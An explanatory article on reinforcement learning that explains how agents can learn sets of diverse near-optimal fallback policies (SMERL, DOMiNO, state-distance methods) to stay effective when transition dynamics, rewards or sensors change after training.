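# Diverse near-optimal policies as fallbacks when a reinforcement learning environment changes

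## Why a single optimal policy can fail when its environment changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training usually produces one policy, a rule for choosing actions that works best in the environment where the agent practised. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of relying on one policy with the example of walking through a forest that has several paths to the far side. A standard agent may learn only the shortest path, and is stuck if that path becomes impassable. A person who has practised the same walk also remembers longer paths through the forest and can take one of those instead.

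One line of research tries to give agents fallback policies. The agent learns the best policy along with others that earn slightly less reward and behave differently, so that at least one of them might still work after the environment changes.

### States, policies and return

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the walker's position in the forest. An action is something the agent can do there, such as moving north. A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in that state. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The transition dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a.

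The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the expected return of a policy π is R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. The optimal policy π* has the highest expected return. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

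In a fully observed environment, such as chess, the policy receives the true state s, but in a partly observed one it receives only an observation o = O(s), where the observation model O maps the true state to what the agent perceives. Driving is partly observed because a car detects other vehicles only through imperfect sensors. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues point out in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022) that bad weather can severely degrade these sensors, and that the best way to drive then changes.

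In the forest example, suppose the state holds only the walker's position, and the policy picks "north" all along the shortest path. Then a tree falls across the path. When the walker reaches the tree, the policy receives a position that was common in training and picks "north" as before. But P has changed, so a step north now leaves the walker in the same place. Since the position stays the same, the policy keeps picking "north" until the episode ends. A camera that shows the tree would not necessarily help, because if no tree ever lay across a path in training, the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to one.

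### Three kinds of environment shift

An environment shift is a change, after training, in how the environment responds to actions or in what the agent observes of it, while the task stays the same. Lecerf and colleagues likewise keep the goal fixed while the environment changes in some unknown way. Kumar and colleagues' formal setting also allows the reward to change.

The fallen tree is a local change in transition dynamics. P differs at only a few states, so a route that avoids those states is as good as before. Kumar and colleagues created the same situation for simulated robots by placing an obstacle on the way to the goal.

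A failed motor changes the agent's body. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by disabling some of a robot's motors for periods of varying length. Mathematically, this is again a change in P, since the same command now produces a different movement, but the robot carries the fault along every route. A robot can avoid a tree by taking a different route, but it is much less certain that a different way of walking would compensate for a failed motor. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks with built-in disturbances, distinguishes changes to the robot from changes to its workspace. An "internal dynamic shift" might lengthen the robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, while an "external disturbance" might change the wind, the friction or the distance between a robot arm and its table.

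A degraded sensor changes the observation model but not the world itself. In heavy rain, a car's sensors may report the wrong position for an oncoming vehicle. The policy acts on that position, so it can choose a turn that would have been safe if the position had been correct.

### How much a single policy loses

Even mild disturbances can seriously reduce a policy's performance. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the state that two standard learning algorithms received while controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when it appeared only after training.

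In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that should have left them no harder, and often made them easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. The best deep-learning agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 altered games. Human players who had practiced the originals for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues chose games and variations on which most agents did badly, so 10 out of 15 is not a failure rate for Atari games in general.

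Some of these failures differ from the fallen tree example, where the agent loses its route. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and trained agents rely on the paddle to tell where the ball is. When experimenters hide the opponent or change how it moves, performance drops because the agent learned to watch the wrong thing. A second policy that watched the same paddle would fail too.

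A closer parallel to the forest is Cliff Walking, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that trained on 20 versions of the map in turn, for 100 episodes each. Nineteen of them contained three randomly placed monsters that ended the episode on contact. Policies that could fit each map closely reached the best final scores on it, but their performance dropped the most when the map changed. Penalizing policy complexity reduced the drop, but final performance on each map fell as the penalty grew.

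### Why training discards the second-best route

Suppose each step in the forest gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The short path takes 10 steps and the long one 12, so a policy that takes the long path with probability p has an expected return of −10 − 2p. This return is highest at p = 0 and has a slope of −2 for every p, so a method that follows the slope keeps reducing p as long as it is above zero. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the short path might close one day, because it never closes in the training environment.

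The example reflects a general result. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) recalls that when the aim is to maximise the expected sum of a single reward, there is always a deterministic optimal policy, and that most standard methods are designed to converge to one. The paper's remedy addresses uncertainty about the reward rather than changes in the environment, but its diagnosis applies to both.

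Keeping some randomness in the policy may not be enough to prevent this failure. Many algorithms do so with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours spreading probability over several actions. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the bonus keeps every action possible, including very bad ones. Independent randomness at each step will also rarely produce the long path through the forest, which requires a turn at the right fork followed by a dozen consistent steps.

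Kumar and colleagues observed this in an experiment. They trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, to move a point from the bottom left corner of a square arena to a goal in the upper right. The network was a latent-conditioned policy, meaning that it received an index as an extra input. The index had six possible values, so the network could have acted as six policies with six routes. Nearly all of its paths followed the same straight line to the goal, because the objective did not reward it for taking different routes.

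Agents may well find slower solutions during training, sometimes before they find the fastest one. Ordinary training keeps updating the same network, so the earlier behaviour can be lost. Exploration methods help an agent escape a mediocre solution and reach the best one. Lecerf and colleagues treat retention as a separate problem, because they want the mediocre solution to still be available when training ends.

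### The usual defences and what they require

The most common defence is domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many versions of a simulator so that the real environment resembles one of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used random textures in simulated images to train an object detector that worked on a real robot. For control, designers vary quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as maximising E[J(π; ξ)], where J is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ, and E averages over a distribution of ξ that the designer picks.

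*GzDRL* (2026) reports a modest example of how training conditions affect a policy's performance when the environment changes. A small flying robot had to balance a pendulum. One policy was trained with fixed parameters, the other with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. Over 1,000 episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored about 440 on average and the other about 643, with wide spreads around both. The fixed-parameter policy had scored about 428 in training, so its performance did not collapse when the parameters varied.

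However, wider variation does not always help. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of variation for a humanoid robot that had to hold a given forward speed. The speed error was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with an intermediate one and 0.27 with a wide one. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), wide ranges can reduce performance because a policy that has to be safe under very different dynamics behaves conservatively even on the normal robot. The same text limits the expected benefit to cases where the real system lies within or near the variations used in training.

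Adversarial training replaces the designer's list of variations with a second learner, which disturbs the agent during training in whatever way lowers its performance most. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, say that this often makes training unstable and gives only narrow robustness. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define meta-learning as training an agent on a distribution of tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from that distribution with very little data. Lecerf and colleagues decided against meta-learning for driving because it needs many more samples.

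All three defences need something beyond the original training environment. Domain randomisation needs an environment whose parameters the designer can vary, and a sensible guess at the ranges. An adversary needs the means to disturb the agent during training, within limits that someone has to set. Meta-learning needs a supply of related tasks. A policy set, meaning the optimal policy together with its fallbacks, can be trained in one environment without predicting how it will change. This is an advantage where nobody can make that prediction or vary the environment. After the change, though, the agent has to find out which of its policies still works, and in Kumar and colleagues' version this takes several episodes of trials.

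### The parts of the approach

A method of this kind has four parts. The first is a limit on how much worse a fallback may be than the optimal policy. Kumar and colleagues set a return margin ε and keep only policies with R(π) ≥ R(π*) − ε. With the step costs above, a margin of 3 admits the 12-step path and rules out a 20-step detour. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) instead sets an optimality ratio ρ and requires each policy to earn at least ρ times the optimal return. A policy within the limit is near-optimal, though Lecerf and colleagues call it "sub-optimal".

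The method needs a measure of how much two policies differ. Two walks along the same path, one a step to the left of the other, pass through different states, but a tree across the path would block both. Lecerf and colleagues therefore require the states that two policies visit to be at least a distance d apart, and they concede that the choice of d is subjective.

Training has to make the policies differ without letting their return fall below the limit. Kumar and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for behaving distinctively, called a diversity reward, only when the policy's return is already within the allowed margin.

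Finally, the agent needs a way to choose a fallback once the environment has changed, because most of the set may be useless by then. *AutoQD* (2025), which tested diverse populations of policies under altered dynamics, treats it as normal for many policies to do badly after a substantial change and requires only that some do not. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the agent runs each policy for one episode in the changed environment and keeps the one with the highest return.

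## Which environment changes a set of near-optimal policies can cover

Kumar and colleagues call their method SMERL, short for Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning. They want a set of policies whose best member still does well in the worst environment that the agent might face after training. Write M for the training environment, M′ for a changed one, and R(π; M′) for the expected return of policy π in M′. The goal is then

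Π* = arg max over Π̄ of { min over M′ of [ max over π in Π̄ of R(π; M′) ] },

where Π̄ is a candidate set of policies and M′ ranges over the environments that might occur. The innermost maximum means that the agent uses whichever policy in the set earns most in M′. The minimum picks out the environment in which even this policy earns least. The outer maximum then selects the set for which that lowest return is highest.

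If Π̄ can be any size, the set of all policies is a trivial solution, because adding a policy can never lower the inner maximum. A reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues raised this point at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The same reviewer objected that the submitted version summed the returns across environments, so good results in most environments could offset a very bad one. The published version takes the minimum instead.

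*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) solves a problem of the same form in which only the reward changes. Each reward is a weighted sum of known features. While the dynamics stay fixed, a policy visits the same states, so its average features don't change, and its return under any new reward is a weighted sum of those averages. The algorithm finds the reward under which the current set of policies does worst, trains a policy for that reward, and adds it to the set. It repeats these steps until no new policy improves the worst case.

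This shortcut does not work when the dynamics change, because the change also affects which states a policy visits. An agent that has only the training environment cannot compute how well its policies would perform in every possible M′. Kumar and colleagues therefore limit M′ to environments in which the best policy behaves exactly as it would in training.

### What an unaffected fallback still earns

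A short calculation gives the least that a fallback can earn if the change does not affect it. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. If R(τ) is the return along τ, and p(τ | π, M) is the probability that policy π produces τ in M, then

R(π; M) = Σ p(τ | π, M) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Suppose that π produces every trajectory with the same probability in M′ as in M, and that the rewards along those trajectories are also the same. Then every term in the sum stays the same, so R(π; M′) = R(π; M). If π is within the return margin ε of the optimal policy π*, it follows that

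R(π; M′) ≥ R(π*; M) − ε.

One such policy is enough to guarantee this return for the best member of the set, whatever the change does to the others.

The floor on a fallback's return is relative to the old optimum. Suppose the old optimum was 10, ε is 1, and a new bridge opens a route worth 14. An unaffected fallback still earns at least 9, but that can be up to 5 short of the new optimum.

In an environment with some randomness, a fallback policy may encounter the change only occasionally, and its other episodes are unaffected. If returns lie between 0 and 10 and the fallback encounters the change in one episode out of ten, its expected return falls by at most 1. A fallback with an expected return of 9.5 would still average at least 8.5.

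### Three routes and two return margins

Suppose three routes lead through a forest. Route A returns 10, B returns 9.5 and C returns 7, and an agent that sets out on a blocked route returns 0. A margin of ε = 1 admits policies that return at least 9, which keeps A and B. A margin of ε = 3 lowers the threshold to 7, which adds C. The table gives the return of the best policy in each set.

| Environment | ε = 1 (A and B) | ε = 3 (A, B and C) |
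|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10 | 10 |
| A tree blocks A | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| A bridge shared by A and B collapses | 0 | 7 |

If only route A closes, the wider margin brings no benefit, because route B is within both margins. The wider margin matters when the bridge collapses, because every route that returns at least 9 crosses the bridge.

A policy within the return margin can still be blocked by whatever stops the optimal policy. Suppose a variant of A follows the same path but steps around a puddle, and returns 9.8. It is within both margins and has a higher return than B, but the tree across A's path blocks it too. An agent that can keep only two policies and ranks them by return alone would keep A and this variant, and its return would be 0 after the tree fell.

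If the agent can keep only two policies, the choice also depends on how it weighs rare changes. Suppose the tree is nine times as likely to block A as the bridge is to collapse. Under the worst-case goal, keeping A and C is better than keeping A and B, because the lowest return is 7 instead of 0. But in nine out of ten cases, the agent would get a return of 7 from C when it could have got 9.5 from B.

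*Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) uses a goal that would favour the pair A and B here. The goal is a set that contains a policy within ε of the optimum on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ. A and B meet this condition for ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, since B is the best policy available whenever the tree falls. A and C fail it because C is 2.5 short of B in that case.

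This goal requires a probability for each change, or at least a sample of future tasks, and SMERL has neither. Ge and colleagues group sampled tasks by similarity and train a policy for each group. They prove that even the problem of choosing a single group to cover as many tasks as possible is computationally hard to approximate in general. Their guarantee for returns assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, although they varied the dynamics in some experiments.

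### The environments in SMERL's theory

Kumar and colleagues describe the changes they expect to handle with two sets, one of environments and one of policies. Let π′ be the optimal policy in a changed environment M′. The "MDP robustness set", written S(ε) here, contains every M′ that meets a return condition and a trajectory condition:

- R(π*; M) − R(π′; M) ≤ ε, so the policy that is best after the change was already near-optimal in training.
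- π′ produces the same distribution of trajectories in M′ as in M.

In the forest, B is the best policy after a tree blocks A. B was 0.5 short of the optimum in training, and its trajectories are the same as before, so this environment belongs to S(1). After the bridge collapses, the best policy is C, which was 3 short of the optimum. That environment belongs to S(3) but not to S(1). A larger ε can only add environments to the set.

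If the rewards are also unchanged, π′ has the same return in M′ as in M. The best return after the change is then between R(π*; M) − ε and R(π*; M), so any unaffected policy within the margin is also within ε of the new optimum. A new shortcut is outside S(ε), because the best policy would use it and so behave differently than in training. A storm that slows the walker on every route is also outside S(ε).

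The "policy robustness set", written Π(ε) here, contains every deterministic policy π with R(π*; M) − R(π; M) ≤ ε. Four propositions connect the two sets to SMERL's training objective.

Proposition 1 is that if M′ is in S(ε), its optimal policy π′ is in Π(ε). This follows directly from the return condition.

Proposition 2 is the converse. For every π in Π(ε), there is an environment M′ in S(ε) in which π is optimal. An agent that learned all of Π(ε) would therefore have the optimal policy for every environment in S(ε), and each policy it learned would be optimal in at least one of them.

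Proposition 3 replaces the search over environments with a search over policies in the training environment. If M′ ranges over S(ε), the original goal has the same solution as

arg max over Π̄ of { min over π̂ in Π(ε) of [ max over π in Π̄ of E log p(τ | π) ] },

where E averages over trajectories τ that π̂ produces. The expression is high when, for every near-optimal policy π̂, the set contains a policy that is likely to produce the same trajectories. The agent can make this comparison in M, because the trajectory condition ensures that the relevant policies behave in M as they would in M′.

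Proposition 4 leads to an objective that an algorithm can approximate. Let z be the index given to a latent-conditioned policy. With enough values of z, the solution above is also the solution to

maximise I(τ; z) subject to R(π_z; M) ≥ R(π*; M) − ε for every z.

The mutual information I(τ; z) measures how much a trajectory reveals about the index of the policy that produced it. It is high when different indices lead to different trajectories. SMERL's training rule is a practical approximation of this problem.

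### Repairing the proof of Proposition 2

To prove Proposition 2, Kumar and colleagues try to change the dynamics so that a chosen near-optimal policy π becomes optimal. They multiply the transition probabilities P by π/π*, the probability of an action under π divided by its probability under the original optimal policy π*. The policies in Π(ε) are deterministic, and π* can be too. At a state where π* goes north and π goes east, the ratio is 1/0 for east, which is undefined, and 0 for north, which would make the transition probabilities add up to 0 instead of 1. They also conclude that π* is optimal in the new environment, whereas the proposition is about π.

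Some near-optimal policies cannot be made optimal by changing the dynamics alone. For example, suppose an environment has a single state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0.9 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 9, so a policy that always takes the action with the lower reward is within 1 of the optimal return. Since there is no other state to move to, no change in dynamics can make that policy optimal.

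However, the definition of S(ε) also allows the rewards to change, and this is enough to repair the proof. Keep the dynamics as they are, and subtract a penalty C from the reward whenever the agent takes an action other than the one π would choose:

R̄(s, a) = R(s, a) if a = π(s), and R(s, a) − C otherwise.

A policy is optimal if deviating from it for one action and then following it again never increases the return. If every original reward lies between −1 and 1, every original return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so one deviation can gain at most 2/(1 − γ) before the penalty C is subtracted. Any C above this makes π the unique optimal policy. The return condition holds because π is in Π(ε), and the trajectory condition holds because the dynamics have not changed.

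Proposition 2 is true as Kumar and colleagues state it, but the proof now relies on a change in the reward. The single-state example is a counterexample when the environment changes but the task stays the same, because some near-optimal policies would never be the best choice after such a change.

The repair also reveals a weakness in the worst-case guarantee, because the definition of S(ε) doesn't limit the size of C. Suppose the set lacks some near-optimal policy π, and none of its members reproduces π's trajectories. Then S(ε) contains an environment that penalises every policy in the set, and a larger C makes all their returns arbitrarily low. Such a set therefore has no guaranteed minimum return over the whole of S(ε). The floor from the earlier calculation holds only where the rewards are unchanged and at least one member is unaffected.

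### How many policies the theory requires

The formal version of Proposition 4 requires at least as many index values as there are policies in Π(ε). For example, if an environment has 20 states with two optimal actions in each, every combination of those actions is an optimal policy, so Π(ε) contains at least 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. Kumar and colleagues used five policies in their experiments with simulated robots.

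Many of the million policies may differ in ways that hardly matter. If both actions at each state lead to the same next state, all the policies visit the same states, and their trajectories differ only because a trajectory includes the actions. The proof of Proposition 4 also assumes deterministic dynamics, so that a deterministic policy always produces the same trajectory from a given start.

When a set must contain fewer policies than Π(ε), the formal objectives give little guidance on which ones to keep. Proposition 3's objective has this problem when the policies and dynamics are deterministic. If the set lacks a near-optimal policy with its own distinct trajectory, every member gives that trajectory probability zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the score minus infinity. A set that omits one minor variation therefore gets the same score as a set that omits every alternative route.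 Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller set requires a measure of distance between trajectories to establish how much better one choice of policies is than another.

Adding more index values might not solve the problem either. SMERL uses the mutual information between z and individual states because mutual information over whole trajectories is hard to estimate. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analysed methods that maximise this quantity without a task reward. They proved that, under a technical condition, these methods learn no more distinct policies than there are states, and that further index values only duplicate existing policies. With 20 states and two actions, the limit would be 20, but as many as 2²⁰ policies could each be best for some reward.

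The analysis by Eysenbach and colleagues does not include a return margin, so the limit does not directly apply to SMERL. The limit still weakens the assumption that a latent-conditioned policy with enough indices would eventually learn all of Π(ε).

### When near-optimality does not survive the change

The return floor applies only to a policy whose trajectories stay the same. If they change, being near-optimal in training does not by itself protect the policy. Bossens and Sobey (2022) reached this result in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, which studies agents that reuse a fixed number of policies over a long series of tasks. They considered a policy that is near-optimal on one of two tasks with the same rewards but different dynamics.

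A policy can be near-optimal and still act badly in some states, provided it rarely visits them. After the dynamics change, it may visit them much more often. Bossens and Sobey bound the additional loss by

Σ [d′(s) − d(s)] · ℓ(s),

where d(s) and d′(s) are the shares of time that the policy spends in state s before and after the change, and ℓ(s) is the reward it loses there by acting badly. The sum runs over the states in which it does so.

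Suppose a walking robot loses 0.5 reward per step on a narrow ledge but spends only 1 per cent of its time there. Its average loss is 0.005 per step. If the wind then keeps it on the ledge for 40 per cent of the time, the average loss rises to 0.2, even though neither the policy nor the rewards have changed. The policy is sure to remain near-optimal only if the additional loss is small compared with the change in the optimal reward. According to Bossens and Sobey, this means in practice that the dynamics must be very similar in the states that matter.

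They also give an example in which a single closed passage ruins a good policy. An agent moves along five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and earns more the longer it keeps going in one direction. When the passage from 3 to 4 is closed, the best policy goes back and forth between 0 and 3 and earns an average reward of 1. If the passage from 2 to 3 closes instead, that policy gets stuck at position 2 and earns 0. Turning around at position 2 would have earned 0.5.

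When the dynamics change, the loss from keeping a previously optimal policy can be about as large as the environment permits. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves this for an environment with two possible dynamics, where the policy optimal under one of them has a worst-case return below the best achievable by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Any other policy's shortfall is at most a constant multiple of this, so in the worst case the optimal policy may be little better than an arbitrary one. The theorem shows that such environments exist but does not show how common they are.

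A change in the environment can break a fallback as well as the optimal policy. Route B is safe when the tree falls because it does not go near the tree. Its return of 9.5 in training only determines how much reward the agent gets by switching to it.

### How far the assumptions reach

SMERL's propositions cover changes in transition dynamics and rewards. The environments M and M′ have the same states and actions, and the policy always receives the true state, so the propositions do not cover changes in the observation model.

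Another NeurIPS reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper questioned whether its assumptions would hold in realistic problems. The reviewer thought the test environments seemed designed to make the method work, and expected it to succeed only where the new environment was fairly similar to the old one. In those cases, the reviewer did not see how much the method would improve on domain randomisation or adversarial training.

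In response, Kumar and colleagues agreed that their assumption would not hold in every practical problem. They expect it to hold when an environment changes at only a few nearby states and another near-optimal path exists. Their examples are robots that encounter a few new obstacles or local changes in terrain, and recommender systems in which a few items change while many others remain available. The reviewer welcomed the clarification but kept the original score, citing the method's "somewhat limited applicability and novelty".

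In the published paper, Kumar and colleagues checked this limit by applying forces of different strengths to a simulated walking robot. For each force, they estimated R(π*; M) − R(π′; M), the return lost in the training environment by using the policy that is best under that force. As this loss grew, SMERL's performance under the force fell. The result fits the theory, but a stronger force also makes walking harder for every policy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the return condition.

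Another reviewer asked how anyone could choose ε without changed environments to test it on. Kumar and colleagues had used a changed environment to choose it. They trained agents with ε set to 10, 20 and 30 per cent of an ordinary agent's return and tested them on a simulated runner with an obstacle in its way. They then used the best value, 10 per cent, in all of their robot experiments. The comparison used only one training run for each setting.

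The narrowest margin did best even though S(ε) grows with ε. The theory assumes that the agent learns every policy within the margin, but these agents could keep only five. In the forest, an agent that can keep two policies might use a margin of 3 to learn A and C, which differ most. It is then prepared for the bridge to collapse, but if a tree blocks A, it has to use C and gets a return of 7. With a margin of 1, it would have had B instead and got 9.5.

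## How to measure whether two policies behave differently

Choosing a small set of fallbacks requires a measure of how differently policies behave, so that the set isn't filled with minor variations on the same route. Comparing the weights of the policies' neural networks would not work, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every action the same.

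Comparing actions is better, but it can still mislead. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football simulator in which one player stands idle, far from the ball. If that player starts to act at random, a measure based on actions shows a large difference, even though the team plays as before.

They also describe a five-by-five grid where an agent walks from the top left corner to the bottom right in eight steps. Two policies zigzag along the diagonal, one on each side of it, and a third follows the edge. The two zigzags choose different actions at 8 of the 16 steps they take between them, so their action distance is 1/2. One of the zigzags and the edge policy choose different actions only in the starting square, because each would follow the other's path if placed on it. Their action distance is 1/8, even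 though their paths are much further apart than those of the two zigzags. Measuring how far one path's squares would have to move to match the other's ranks the two zigzags as closer, as expected, with a distance of 5.7 between them and 11.3 between the zigzag and the edge policy.

Most methods compare the states that policies visit, but actions can also matter for some environment changes. If two motors can produce the same movement, policies that rely on different motors may visit the same states, but only one policy will still work when one of the motors fails.

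### Guessing the policy from the state

SMERL measures difference with a discriminator, a second network that receives a state s and estimates the probability q(z | s) that the policy with index z produced it. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an index at random and follows that policy to the end. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise log q(z | s) for the true index. Kumar and colleagues then use its output to compute the diversity reward

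log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing index z.

With five equally likely policies, p(z) is 0.2. If all five visit a state equally often, the discriminator's best estimate of q(z | s) is also 0.2, so the reward, log q(z | s) − log p(z), is zero. If only one policy visits the state, q(z | s) can approach 1 for that policy, and its reward approaches log 5, or about 1.61. If a policy enters a state typical of another policy, and q(z | s) for its own index is 0.05, its reward is about −1.39. The average reward is at most the mutual information between state and index, and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are exact.

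This measure needs only the visited states and the indices, so the designer does not have to define a distance. But the reward depends only on how reliably the discriminator tells the policies apart. Suppose two policies follow parallel lines 20 centimetres apart on the same forest path. A good discriminator can identify each one from its position, so both receive close to the maximum reward for two policies, which is log 2, or about 0.69. Two policies on paths 200 metres apart would receive no more than that, although a fallen tree is much less likely to block both paths.

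Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that mutual information stays the same when all distances shrink or grow, and that small differences are usually easier to learn. They tested DIAYN, the method from which SMERL takes its diversity reward, on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned to hold various poses on the spot instead of walking in different directions. Designers often avoid this by giving the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, but then the policies may differ only in where the robot goes.

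Unlike DIAYN, SMERL includes a task reward. If the task is to run, a policy that stands still will fall outside any reasonable margin of the optimal return. But the discriminator could still distinguish a set of good runners by slight differences in the angle of their heads.

Park and colleagues replace the discriminator with a learned function f that maps states to vectors. Each policy's index z is now a vector too, and the agent maximises

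(f(s_T) − f(s₀)) · z, subject to |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all states x and y,

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of an episode. The constraint prevents f from turning a small change of state into a large score. To score highly, the agent has to end up far from where it started, in a direction that depends on z.

### Distance between expected features

DOMiNO, a method from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, measures the distance between policies directly. The designer first chooses features φ(s, a), a list of numbers that describes each pair of state and action. In most of their experiments, the features are the positions and velocities of a simulated robot's joints. If dᵢ(s, a) is the share of time that policy i spends in each pair, its expected features are

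ψᵢ = Σ dᵢ(s, a) φ(s, a),

and the distance between policies i and j is |ψᵢ − ψⱼ|.

For example, suppose a two-legged robot has two features. The first is 1 when the left foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the right foot. Policy 1 mostly hops on the left foot, with ψ₁ = (0.8, 0.2). Policy 2 uses both feet, with ψ₂ = (0.5, 0.6). The difference ψ₁ − ψ₂ is (0.3, −0.4), so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

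To increase this distance, DOMiNO gives policy i the diversity reward

φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where j is the policy with the closest expected features. Policy 1 therefore gets 0.3 when only its left foot is on the ground, −0.4 when only its right foot is, and −0.1 when both are. For policy 2 the signs are reversed. Each policy earns more by doing more of whatever already sets it apart. On average policy 1 gets 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and policy 2 gets 0.09, which add up to 0.25, the square of the distance.

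For a set of n policies, the objective is to maximise

½ Σᵢ minⱼ |ψᵢ − ψⱼ|²,

where j can be any policy other than i. The minimum prevents the set from scoring well with duplicates. Ten policies that consisted of five copies each of two very different gaits would have a large average distance between pairs, but every policy would have an identical neighbour, so this objective would be zero.

The reward is the gradient of the objective, so it changes as the policies change. Zahavy and colleagues borrow this technique from problems where it provably finds the best solution. They acknowledge that maximising distance is not one of those problems, and rely on experiments to show that the technique works.

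DOMiNO also has a variant that stops pushing policies apart once they reach a target distance ℓ₀. If ℓᵢ is the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour, the objective becomes

Σᵢ (0.5 ℓᵢ² − 0.2 ℓᵢ⁵ / ℓ₀³),

and the reward becomes

(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ).

In the example, the distance is 0.5. With a target of 1, the factor multiplying the reward is 0.875, so the robot's reward for standing on its left foot under policy 1 falls from 0.3 to about 0.26. With a target of 0.5, the factor is zero, so the policies can be optimized for the task alone. With a target of 0.4, the factor is about −0.95, which draws the policies back together.

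Expected features can hide a difference between policies because they are averages. Suppose the only feature is the walker's position to the left or right of a central path. A policy that detours 10 metres to the left in half of its episodes and 10 metres to the right in the other half has an average position of zero. So does a policy that always takes the central path. The measured distance between the two policies is therefore zero, although a tree on the central path would block only the second.

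Giving every state its own feature would avoid this, since the expected features would equal the occupancy. But then any two routes with no states in common would count as equally different, whether they ran side by side or at opposite ends of the forest.

### Comparing states one pair at a time

Fu and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the distance between individual states before they average. Their general measure is

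D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[g(|s − s′|)],

where s is a state that πᵢ visits, s′ is one that πⱼ visits, and g converts the distance between them into a score. They train policies one after another, and reward each new policy for staying away from the states that earlier ones visited.

One version of the reward is, up to a constant factor,

−E[exp(−|s − s′|² / 2σ²)],

where σ sets the scale. The penalty is 0.61 for two states σ apart and only 0.01 for two states 3σ apart. Beyond that distance there is almost nothing left to gain, so σ determines how far apart the policies need to be.

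The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one policy's visited states would have to move to match the other's. Like the discriminator, it uses a learned function to tell the policies apart, but the scores this function gives two states can differ by no more than the distance between them. If positions are in metres, the scores of two walkers 20 centimetres apart can differ by at most 0.2, while those of two walkers 200 metres apart can differ by up to 200.

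In one test, Fu and colleagues trained sets of four policies for a simulated humanoid and compared their joint torques, which none of the diversity measures had received as input. The average distance between policies was 0.71 with the Wasserstein version, 0.53 with the other version, and 0.01 with SMERL.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the discriminator. Fu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, and their version of DOMiNO, which uses a distance instead of a discriminator, also scored 0.01. They also accept lower returns in exchange for diversity. On average, the Wasserstein policies earned 71 per cent of an ordinary agent's return and SMERL's earned 80 per cent. An optimality ratio of 0.9 would therefore exclude the average policy from either set.

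In simulated football, Fu and colleagues counted how many different passing routes each set of four policies used to score from a corner kick. Their method, which uses the Wasserstein distance, found 3.0 routes on average, and SMERL found 1.0. Four ordinary training runs with different random seeds found 2.0, so the diversity reward in this version of SMERL produced fewer routes than changing the random seed did. When Fu and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance in their method with a measure based on actions, the average fell to 1.7.

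### Behaviour descriptors

A behaviour descriptor summarises a policy in a few numbers. Quality-diversity search divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and keeps the policy with the highest return in each cell. For a walking robot, designers often use the share of time that each foot touches the ground, as in the two-feature example. Splitting each number's range into ten gives 100 cells for two feet but 10,000 for a descriptor with four numbers, so descriptors have to be short.

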